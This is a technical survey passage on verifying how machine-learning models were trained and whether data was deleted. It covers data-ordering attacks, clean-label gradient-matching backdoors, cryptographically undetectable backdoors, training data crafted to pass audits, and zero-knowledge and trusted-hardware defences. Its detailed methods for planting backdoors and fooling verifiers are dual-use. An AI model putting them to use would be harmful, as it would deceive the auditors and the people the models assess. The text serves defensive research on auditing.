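The system also derives the random seed for training from the latest block of the blockchain and the trainer's identity. A finished model trained with another seed can't produce a valid record. The seed fixes the batches, and Zhao's group expects the verifier to get exactly the same parameters, which would remove the tolerance that earlier fakes exploited. This depends on solving rounding differences between machines. The group proposes using high precision and a very small tolerance, but describes experiments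 on only one computer.

Those experiments, on handwritten digits and CIFAR images, tested five attacks: a model trained earlier, a stolen model, random certificates, random changes to the parameters and a modified training process. None of them passed verification, but a trainer who did part of the work honestly sometimes passed, depending on how many stages the verifiers replayed. The paper counts the attacks by Zhang's and Fang's groups as examples of a modified training process and doesn't report separate results for them.

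Verifiers also need a reason to do their work. If penalties stop everyone from cheating, a verifier can save effort by approving every record unread, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Zhao and colleagues have the trainer run a secret selection of stages with one of two alternative seeds. Verifiers earn extra for reporting which stages these are and which seed the trainer used, which they can't do reliably without replaying the stages.

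The calculation assumes that a forger's only gain is the saved computation. A company that hides pirated books or a deleted person's data gains something else, which could be worth far more than one stage of training. OVIG's model includes this private benefit, V. If p is the chance of detection, η the chance that an honest provider fails, and the saved computation and the reward are small enough to ignore, the provider must stand to lose at least

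$$\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p-\eta}$$

Su's group uses η = 0.005. If the benefit is $1 million and 200 of 1,000 intervals are false, a deposit of about $11,000 is enough when 20 intervals are checked. If only one interval is false, the deposit must be about $65 million.

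## Choosing the data, order or randomness of genuine training

A provider can mislead a verifier without falsifying its training record. Suppose the regulator requires the face-recognition company to make its next model exactly reproducible, as OPEN-1B's developers did with theirs. The company complies, and a verifier can replay every training step with bit-for-bit identical results. If the company still chooses the training examples, their order and the random numbers training starts from, it can use those choices to steer the model while keeping the record accurate.

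### What the order of clean data can do

Training software normally shuffles the examples before each epoch, and verifiers rarely check how. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls only the shuffling. They imagined the attack coming from malicious code in a disk, a file system or the software that draws the batches, all of which a dishonest provider already controls.

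Order matters because each step changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. If L_j is the average loss on the j-th of N batches, the parameters after all N steps are approximately

$$w_{N+1} \approx w_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1)$$

where ∇²L_j describes how the gradient of batch j changes as the parameters change. The middle term is the same in any order. The last term pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it depends on the order.

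A model with one parameter, w, starts at w = 1 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1 on two examples, whose gradients are 4w and w − 2. If it trains on the example with gradient 4w first, w moves to 0.6 and then to 0.74. In the opposite order, w moves to 1.1 and then to 0.66.

The attacker in the experiments couldn't see the model, so they trained a smaller one on the same data, ranked the data by the smaller model's loss, and used the ranking to set the training order, for example from lowest to highest loss. They either reordered whole batches without changing their contents or regrouped individual examples into new batches. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four such orders.

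| Data | Normal shuffling | Whole batches moved | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News articles | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These results come from each model's best epoch. When the attacker regrouped examples, the best epoch was the first, while the attacker was still collecting the data. The image classifiers then fell to roughly the level of guessing. Reordering whole batches barely reduced the news classifier's performance.

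Interfering in a single epoch can also reduce accuracy long afterwards. When the attacker interfered only in epoch 10, filling each batch with a single class lowered accuracy for more than 90 epochs. Sorting whole batches by loss in that epoch instead left accuracy three percentage points lower at epoch 100.

### Teaching a backdoor with clean examples

A provider has little reason to ruin its own model, but it may want a backdoor. Shumailov's group planted one without the usual stamped and mislabelled training pictures. They calculated the gradient that a doctored batch X̂ would produce, then searched the genuine dataset D for a clean, correctly labelled batch X with nearly the same gradient:

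$$\min_{X \subset D} \big\lVert \nabla L(\hat{X}; w) - \nabla L(X; w) \big\rVert$$

A closely matching clean batch moves the parameters in almost the same way as the doctored one. Batch replacement after training exploits the same effect, but here the provider finds the batch before the step and actually trains on it, so there is no forging error to detect.

The group trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then trained it on ten more batches, each the best of about 300 random candidates. Their most effective trigger was a flag-like pattern over the picture. With 32 pictures per batch, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of test pictures carrying the pattern, compared with 11% after normal training and 99.7% after training on doctored pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 78.5%, about one percentage point below normal.

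The success rate had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across target classes, and it fell to 69% with batches of 128. A pattern of nine white lines reached only 34% with batches of 32. An attacker who couldn't see the model and calculated gradients on a substitute reached between 49% and 68% with the flag.

Larger batches make this attack less effective, although they make it easier to replace a batch in a finished record. This is probably because the gradients of large random batches cluster around the dataset's average, and the gradient needed to train in a backdoor is not near that average.

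The face-recognition company could try the same method with the woman's deleted picture as the target, choosing batches of permitted photographs whose updates resemble the ones her picture would have produced. The claim "We trained this model only on dataset D" would then be true of every step, but the company would have kept her picture and used it to choose the batches. Kong's group did something close to this when they ran every step on substitute batches to build their repudiation records.

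### An order that the provider did not choose

Requiring each example to appear exactly once per epoch would not be enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and ten batches of 32 contain only 320, so a provider could probably fit the chosen batches into an otherwise ordinary epoch without repeating any picture.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is for the provider to commit to the dataset, after which the verifier supplies a random seed. A public random number generator turns the seed into the order of the examples. The chance that a random batch matches the target as well as the best of 300 is about 1 in 300, so the chance of ten such batches in a row at a given point is about

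$$300^{-10} \approx 2 \times 10^{-25}$$

A provider that can compute the seed before it commits to its data can try many seeds, but it gets only one try if the seed arrives afterwards. Choi and colleagues calculate the order from a hash of the dataset, which stops a provider from choosing the order directly. But the provider can change one character in the data to get a new order, and repeat this until it gets one it likes. Shumailov's group found that most models had learned the backdoor after three to five chosen batches. Getting three suitable batches in a row by chance would take about 27 million tries on average, and each try would mean retraining up to that point, because a new seed changes all the earlier batches too. That is more computation than most providers have, but if one order in a hundred produces the effect a provider wants, finding it would take only about a hundred runs.

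An exact record such as OPEN-1B's can prove that the data order follows from a stated seed, but not that nobody tried other seeds first.

### Backdoors that only their maker can find

The seed usually also determines the random initial parameters. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that control over random numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that reverses any decision by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank wants to know whether the model has such a backdoor.

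If the bank can only send applications to the model and read the decisions, the company can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the secret key. The company adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid.

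Without the secret key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which this model differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help the bank produce a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the company can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every loss.

The signature backdoor defeats tests of a model's outputs, but the construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from someone who can read the parameters. Replaying a complete training record should also expose the checker, since no training step produced it.

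The result for random-feature models is much stronger, because it holds even if the bank has all the parameters and the training data. One such model decides according to the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where x is the application written as d numbers. Training draws the lists g_i and the shifts b_i at random, never changes them, and learns only the weights a_i. An honest provider draws each number in g_i from a bell curve. The dishonest company instead draws lists that look the same but have a hidden relation to a secret list s: for every i, the product ⟨g_i, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half.

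Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, a feature of cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, the total does too, and the model reverses its decision.

To find the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish these lists from honestly drawn ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do so if certain lattice problems are hard, even if the bank sees the random numbers that the company used. The company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changed only how it drew those numbers, so a proof that it trained the model correctly would not expose the change unless the proof also covered the draw.

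The required change to an application can be small, affecting about d^ε of its d numbers, where the company can choose any fixed ε above zero. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is about 10 numbers, ignoring constant factors. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

The paper gives a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose random weights carry a faint signal along a few inputs. Both constructions require the random first layer to keep its starting values. Developers of ordinary deep networks train all the layers, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values could survive that training, so it doesn't show that the face-recognition company could do the same with a modern image model.

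As with order, the verifier can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. Requiring the provider to generate the numbers from a seed using a public generator is also a strong defence against this particular construction. For a fixed secret s, an honestly drawn feature has roughly a 10% chance of shifting to within 0.05 of half a turn. The chance that 1,000 independent features all do so is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the provider could not realistically find a suitable seed by trying many.

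These remedies suit a customer who specifies the training algorithm and only needs someone else's computers. Goldwasser's group think it is much harder to protect a customer who also relies on the provider's expertise, because the provider then designs the training.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

"Undetectable" here means that finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Nobody has proved this for any of the problems involved, and AI systems produced several surprising results in cryptography in late 2026.

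The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in existing cryptography. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. If a particular signature scheme were broken, people other than the provider might be able to use backdoors built on it, but the provider could build new ones on a different scheme, and the theorem would fail only if no one-way function existed.

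The random-feature backdoor relies on the difficulty of a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, with a running time that grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices and that other results in the same release strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. The panel also mentions new conventional attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. The backdoor's guarantee still holds because it depends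 on the hardness of a problem on arbitrary lattices.

The quantum attack is far from practical, even against the structured lattices behind current encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

The ReLU backdoor depends on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture concerns a group of n people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. Someone may then secretly choose k people and make them all friends with one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this happened when k is well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known in that range despite decades of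 effort, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail. Cryptographers still build on the conjecture, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

So none of the three assumptions has been broken so far. But the guarantees concern what happens as the problems grow, and they give little assurance for small models. Lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy, so a random-feature model that reads only ten numbers from a loan form couldn't hide this kind of backdoor.

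### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. The 2022 paper analyses smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an application and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the company's secret change. But a company that knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

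Another weakness is that a malicious trainer can corrupt a model's answers for every input near a chosen one (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). All the noisy copies then give the wrong answer, with no noticeable effect on average accuracy.

Their own method builds on a technique for correcting unreliable programs, and it avoids querying the model at or near the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs but fails on some. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. These inputs look random, so the program is usually right. The user can repeat this for many values of u and take the majority answer, which is almost certainly correct, without finding out where the program fails.

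Suppose a model predicts a number and the true answers lie close to a linear function. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two predictions to that input. Each point on its own looks like a random draw from the population of inputs, where the model is usually accurate. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. This requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values n.

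Extending a line magnifies errors, though. If the input is at 0 and the two points are at 0.8 and 1.0, the estimate is

$$5 f(0.8) - 4 f(1.0)$$

so errors of 0.01 in each answer can add up to 0.09. In high dimensions the errors grow by a factor proportional to n. A refined version reduces this to about n^0.9, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree k, the factor is of order (nk²)^k, which quickly becomes enormous.

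A related method repairs a whole model at once when the inputs are lists of yes-or-no values and the true answers follow a fairly simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then re-estimates their importance from fresh labelled data. If the assumptions hold, the repaired model has essentially the same distribution whether or not the original contained a backdoor.

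The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with random samples, but needs to know how the inputs are distributed and usually has to assume that the true answers are a linear or low-degree function of them. Nobody expects the identity of a face to be such a function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems. Removing a backdoor also wouldn't help the regulator check whether the company's claim about its training data was true.

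### Training data made for the audit

A provider that writes its own training data can mislead an auditor even if the data order is random and the random numbers are generated honestly. Luck and colleagues consider an insurer that saves money by denying claims and must prove that its claims model is accurate. The auditor uses a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that the model was trained honestly on committed data and that it performs well on an audit dataset. If the insurer has already seen the audit dataset, it can write training data that produces a terrible model and still pass both checks.

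Their main attack uses decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no questions. The insurer includes the audit cases in its training data with their correct labels, and surrounds each one with slightly altered cases labelled "deny". Ordinary training then produces a tree that gives the right answer on every audit case and denies nearly everything else. The group prove that the tree can approve only cases within the chosen small distance of an audit case.

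They tested versions of this attack on six public datasets covering subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit set usually had 1,000 cases, and they set aside 30% of each dataset to measure real performance. One attack produced a model that scored over 99% in the audit but under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. The second score is worse than flipping a coin because, at full strength, the attack also reversed the labels of the ordinary training data, so the model learned to give wrong answers.

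An insurer would care more about the denial rate. In a test on employment data, where one of the two outcomes stood in for a denied claim, the forged model denied close to 100% of new cases, so its accuracy on them was about 60%, roughly the share for which denial was correct. In the audit, its denial rate stayed near an honest model's and its accuracy approached 100%.

For fairness, the group used demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups:

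$$\Delta = \big|\Pr[h(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 0] - \Pr[h(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 1]\big|$$

A gap of 0 means equal rates, and a gap of 1 means everyone in one group gets a favourable answer and nobody in the other does. The provider labelled the audit cases at random, so neither group did better in the audit. The provider labelled the cases around them by sex. On three datasets, the resulting models had a gap near 0 in the audit and near 1 on fresh data.

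The accuracy and fairness attacks still worked when the provider knew only part of the audit data. They were less effective on neural networks, which are harder to control than decision trees. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% accuracy in the audit and 69.8% on held-out cases. It would fail an audit that required 95%, but the gap of 19 percentage points could still matter a great deal to the people it was used to assess. A modified attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

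### Why statistical tests miss the forged data

An auditor might ask for proof that the training data resemble the audit data. The provider can make them similar by adding more copies of the audit cases to the training data. With ten features, the attack adds 20 altered neighbours for each audit case. If the training data also contain 1,980 copies of each audit case, the neighbours make up 1% of the training data, and the averages and spreads of the two datasets almost agree.

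Luck's group prove that this defeats any test based on a statistic that can be estimated from a histogram and barely changes when one case is added. Their experiments used Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spreads. At a significance level of 5%, the tests should flag about 5% of honest datasets, but they flagged none of the forged ones. The forged data looked more like the audit data than honest data did. For age in the employment data, among cases with one of the two labels, the t statistic was 0.003 for forged data and 0.65 for honest data.

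Such close agreement might make an auditor suspicious, but a provider can use fewer copies, at some risk of failing the audit. An auditor could catch exact copies by requiring a proof that no audit case appears in the training data. This requirement probably wouldn't stop the attack for long, because the version for neural networks already uses slightly altered copies.

The group then examined nine published schemes for certifying models and judged six at least partly vulnerable. In two of the six, one for fair decision trees and one for private training, the provider proves something about data it chose. In a third, the provider generates the synthetic data for the fairness audit. The other three certify accuracy and don't specify when the provider sees the audit data. Their designers suggest public datasets, which a provider could know in advance.

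Of the three schemes that resist the attack, one makes the provider commit to its model before the customer reveals the test data, and the other two check fairness on the questions customers actually ask. None of the nine schemes guarantees good behaviour on the wider population. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes isn't broken, but that the schemes prove less than an auditor needs to know.

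### Audit data drawn after the model is fixed

Their remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. The provider then proves how the committed model performs on those cases. This works whatever training data the provider chose, because the provider can't fit the model to cases that the auditor hasn't drawn yet.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many cases the auditor needs. If a model has a true error rate e and makes a share ê of mistakes on n independent fresh cases, then

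$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{e} - e| \ge \delta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and allows a margin of δ = 2 percentage points. The model passes if it errs on at most 7% of the fresh cases. With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. This is an upper bound on the chance that a model meeting the 5% standard fails, and on the chance that a model with a true error rate above 9% passes. Halving the margin to one percentage point requires four times as many cases for the same bound.

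Exposing the most extreme forgeries takes far fewer. A model that is right 30% of the time on fresh cases has a chance of

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

of getting ten in a row right.

Checking fairness takes more data, because the precision depends on the size of the smaller group. In Luck's version, the auditor can conclude only that the true gap is within 4δ of the permitted one, with an error probability of at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of 10,000 cases, m is 500. Keeping the error probability below 0.1% then requires δ of about 0.09, so a model that passes could exceed the permitted gap by 0.36. An auditor can reduce this margin by sampling more people from the smaller group.

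The calculation covers one model and one set of fresh cases. If a provider could submit 1,000 bad models, each tested on new cases, the bound on the chance that at least one passes would rise to about 67%. Reusing the same cases would be worse, since the provider learns them in the first audit and can train on them for the next. The auditor has to keep collecting new cases, hide the cases from the provider with further cryptography, or audit the model continuously on real users' questions. The fresh cases must also come from the population the model will serve. Otherwise, an insurer could pass an audit on one country's claims and then use the model in another.

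Auditors learn little about rare cases from an average over fresh ones. If a model treats one person in a million unfairly, 10,000 random cases have only a 1% chance of including such a person. They would almost never include an input that triggers a backdoor that needs a secret key, so auditors need control over the random seed as well as fresh data.

Fresh audit data also don't help against Luck's attack on privacy certificates. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide the effect of any single record. If the provider includes ten copies of a person's record, that person's effect can be up to ten times larger, but the noise stays the same. The provider can still truthfully prove that it followed the private training procedure. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their record, so the provider could prove that no two records came from the same signer. They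 leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

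## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

To replay a training record, a verifier has to see the data and checkpoints, set an error tolerance and choose the right steps to check. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, and a regulator could use one to check how a face-recognition company trained its model without seeing any of the photographs. The company has to generate the proof, which still takes an enormous amount of computation for all but small models.

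### How a short proof can cover a long computation

The company and the regulator first agree on the training program, and software then rewrites it as a list of equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for neural networks. Every addition and multiplication becomes an equation between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, the company shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

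A company that faked the training would break at least one equation, but there are far too many to check one by one. Proof systems therefore pack them into polynomials and test those at random points. Suppose the company claims that

$$(X+1)(X+2) = X^2 + 4X + 1$$

The left side equals X² + 3X + 2, so the two sides differ by X − 1 and agree only at X = 1. A regulator who picks X at random catches the false claim unless they pick 1. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so one test misses a false claim with probability at most d/p. If d is a million and p is near 2²⁵⁶, this bound is about 2⁻²³⁶.

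The regulator never sees the polynomials, because they encode the photographs and the parameters. The company commits to them beforehand, then reveals their values at the chosen point and proves that those values match the commitment.

This arithmetic is exact, so there is no tolerance for a forger to exploit. But GPUs train with floating-point numbers, and existing systems convert the model to whole numbers first. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the proof then covers a different computation from the one the GPU ran. The company could avoid this problem by serving the model that the proved computation produced, if that model is good enough.

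### One deletion request, link by link

For the woman's picture, a complete chain of proofs would look like this:

| Stage | What the company commits to or proves | Forgery it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | It commits to the dataset and proves that her picture is in it | Deleting the picture from a model that never used it |
| Original training | The agreed program turned random parameters and the committed data into the committed model | An invented record, or a genuine one with replaced batches |
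| Deletion | The new dataset is the old one without her picture | Keeping the picture, or quietly adding other data |
| Retraining | The program ran on the new dataset, with batches the company did not choose | Keeping the old model, or picking batches that imitate its updates |
| Each answer | The answer comes from the committed new model | Using one model for the regulator and another for the public |
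| Each later update | Her picture is still absent | Deleting the picture and adding it back later |

A company that retrained honestly and proved it, but kept serving model A, would pass every stage except the one that covers answers. Luck and colleagues describe how to close this gap by having the provider send each customer a proof that the answer came from the committed model.

Customers who don't ask for proofs could still get answers from A. To save computation, the company could sign every answer instead of proving each one, and the regulator could demand proofs for a random sample later. If 1% of the signed answers could not have come from the new model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

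### Proving that a deleted record stays deleted

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning, as a game played by a dishonest provider. In each round, the provider either adds data and trains or deletes data and unlearns, then publishes commitments and a proof. It may choose all the data. The provider wins if all its proofs are valid, including one that it deleted a certain record, and that record is back in the training data in a later round. A scheme is secure if no efficient provider can win with more than negligible probability.

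Because the datasets are hidden, the definition must also rule out proofs about datasets that don't exist. It requires an extractor, an algorithm that could recover the datasets from the provider's computation whenever the proofs are valid.

The group's scheme keeps two lists of hashes, one for training records and one for deleted records. In each round, the provider supplies a SNARK, a proof that is short compared with the computation it covers. The proof shows that the agreed algorithm ran on the right data, that the deleted list still contains every earlier deletion, and that the two lists share no records.

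The deleted list is a hash chain. If r_i is the hash of the i-th deleted record, the chain is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

and the provider publishes the last value. Suppose the woman's picture is the third of five deletions. The company gives her h₂, r₄ and r₅. She hashes her own record, computes h₃, h₄ and h₅, and compares the result with the published value. If they match, her picture is on the deleted list, so it can't be on the training list. This takes less than a second.

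She also has to check the proofs for all later rounds, or trust an auditor to do so, because the company could otherwise add the picture back. Eisenhofer's group prove that the scheme is secure if the SNARK is sound and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They leave it to other work to link the model to its answers.

The scheme doesn't stop the company from adding the picture back under another name. Two users may upload the same picture, so each record includes a unique identifier. If the company invents a user who uploads the woman's picture, the new record has a different hash and every proof remains valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues call these "Sybil" records and exclude them from their definition. A public log of added records could expose the copy, but not whether it came from the company or an honest friend.

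The main experiment used linear regression on 100 artificial examples with ten features each. The provider trained for three epochs and then deleted ten examples using one of three methods.

| Unlearning method | Time to prove training | Time to prove deletion | Time to check the deletion proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting recorded updates (amnesiac) | 4 min 32 s | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
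| Training to raise the loss on deleted examples | 4 min 31 s | 53 s | 20 s |

Another version of the proof system cut checking time to about one second, after a one-time setup of eight minutes, but raised the time to prove training to about 34 minutes. The largest model was a neural network with four hidden units and roughly 50 parameters. Proving its training on 100 examples took 24 minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

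The faster deletion methods are approximate, so a valid proof that the company ran one doesn't show that all of the deleted examples' influence is gone.

### Signatures from a trusted processor

Weng and colleagues handle much larger models by using Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that creates an enclave, a protected area whose contents other software on the machine can't read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program in the enclave, and Intel's verification service confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. The "proof" of training is then little more than a signature, but the verifier has to trust Intel and the design of its hardware.

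The system follows the SISA method and trains a separate model on each shard of the data. It divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint after each. If the woman's picture is in the fourth of six slices, the enclave retrains from the checkpoint saved after the third.

Memory was the main difficulty, because the widely used version of SGX gave programs about 94 megabytes, while the data for one shard took 133. The data and checkpoints therefore sit outside the enclave, where the provider could tamper with them, so each item carries an authentication code that lets the enclave detect changes. The enclave keeps a compact filter containing a short fingerprint of every permitted record, and a random seed for every checkpoint. When a record is deleted, the enclave removes its fingerprint and erases the seeds of all the checkpoints the record influenced,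 so the provider can't pass off an old checkpoint as current.

The data owner checks only the signatures on the data, the final model and its predictions, because the enclave has already checked the earlier checkpoints. The owner can't check every prediction, so a second enclave can monitor the first and report any prediction that didn't come from the current model.

Weng's group tested a network with 600 inputs and 128 hidden units, about 77,000 parameters, on a dataset of shopping records. They divided 280,367 training records into five shards of about 56,000 and trained on one of them. The checks added about three megabytes of storage. Accuracy was 95.14% before deletion, and deleting a single record changed it little. Adding, finding or removing a record in the filter took less than 0.04 microseconds, compared with 6 to 13 microseconds for a standard tree of hashes.

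### Correct computation on a chosen batch

*zkUnlearner* criticises both systems for not preventing batch replacement. A proof of correct computation shows that the company calculated the right update for a batch, but not how it chose the batch. When the company retrains without the woman's picture, it could still pick batches of permitted photographs that imitate her picture's effect, and every proof would be valid.

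The criticism is slightly unfair to Eisenhofer's scheme, in which the agreed settings can include a random seed that determines the batches. But the scheme also lets the provider run the setup, and a provider that picks the seed can try many seeds.

As a remedy, *zkUnlearner* has the company select its batches using a verifiable random function. The function uses a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number, along with a proof that the number is correct. Each combination of key and input has only one valid number, so the key's holder can't pick a more convenient one.

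With 1,024 examples, one of them deleted, the company could otherwise choose among about 3.3 × 10²³ batches of ten. With verifiable selection, it gets only the 103 batches that the random numbers produce in each epoch. If each batch has a chance q of closely imitating an update that used the deleted example, the chance that at least one of N batches does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If q = 10⁻⁹, a match almost certainly exists among all the possible batches, but the chance that the 103 random ones include a match is only about one in ten million. A real forger couldn't search 10²³ batches, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit. The researchers also don't know q for real networks. Still, the company can no longer search at all, as long as it fixed both its key and its data before it could compute the random numbers.

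The published formula converts a random number r into a position in the dataset by computing r mod (|D| − 1), where |D| is the number of examples. This has only |D| − 1 possible results, so one example can never be selected. A valid proof would confirm that the company ran this formula, even though the formula contains a mistake.

Random batches don't help when the dataset contains another example with almost the same gradient as the deleted one. Such an example preserves much of the deleted one's influence in whatever batch it appears. *zkUnlearner* therefore has the company prove, before each update, whether any example x_m in the batch satisfies

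$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_m, y_m) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) \rVert \le \xi$$

where x_u is the deleted example and ξ is a threshold. This also catches examples that look quite different but have a similar effect on the model. It would probably flag many innocent ones too. Once a model has learned most of its training data, most gradients are close to zero and therefore close to one another.

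The researchers leave open what to do with a flagged example. Removing it could violate the rights of the person who supplied it. A malicious user could also have other people's data removed by submitting similar examples and asking for those to be deleted.

To handle deletion itself, the scheme leaves the original dataset in place and adds a hidden bit b_i for each example, with 1 for keep and 0 for delete. The gradient becomes

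$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w; x_i, y_i)$$

For each new request, the company combines the old and new bits so that an example stays only if both are 1, which means a deleted example can never return. Outsiders don't learn which examples the company deleted, or how many. The bits added only 1.6% to the number of equations for linear regression and 0.17% for a neural network.

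On a desktop-class processor, proving one training step with a batch of 50 took 0.37 seconds for linear regression and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The similarity check took another 0.62 seconds. Anyone could check a proof in 0.2 seconds, and each proof was 192 bytes long. But proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a run of 78,000 steps would take about 20 hours to prove, even for this network of roughly 40 parameters.

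### How large a model anyone can prove

Proving takes so much computation partly because proof systems use numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. The company must also account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

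For ordinary training, where every parameter can change, published systems handle only small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 78,000 iterations would take more than two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention zkDL, which handles networks with tens of millions of parameters.

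Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that existing proofs of training inherently require work proportional to the number of iterations, and propose a different approach. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes proofs of retraining as too demanding for models on personal devices and instead proves that an approximate form of unlearning was carried out.

For language models with billions of parameters, proofs of training cover only fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves all the calculations in a LoRA training step on models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes between 122 and 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds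 each, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the added matrices. At the faster speed, proving an epoch of 10,000 steps would take about two days. Its method links the proofs to the origin of the data and combines them into a final proof that a laptop can check in 181 milliseconds.

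In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to its finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the provider proves the model's loss on that text. Despite the paper's full title, this doesn't prove how the model was trained. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A regulator could use these proofs to run membership inference on a committed model without seeing its parameters. But the regulator would still have no comparison model, and the proofs don't link the model to any training data.

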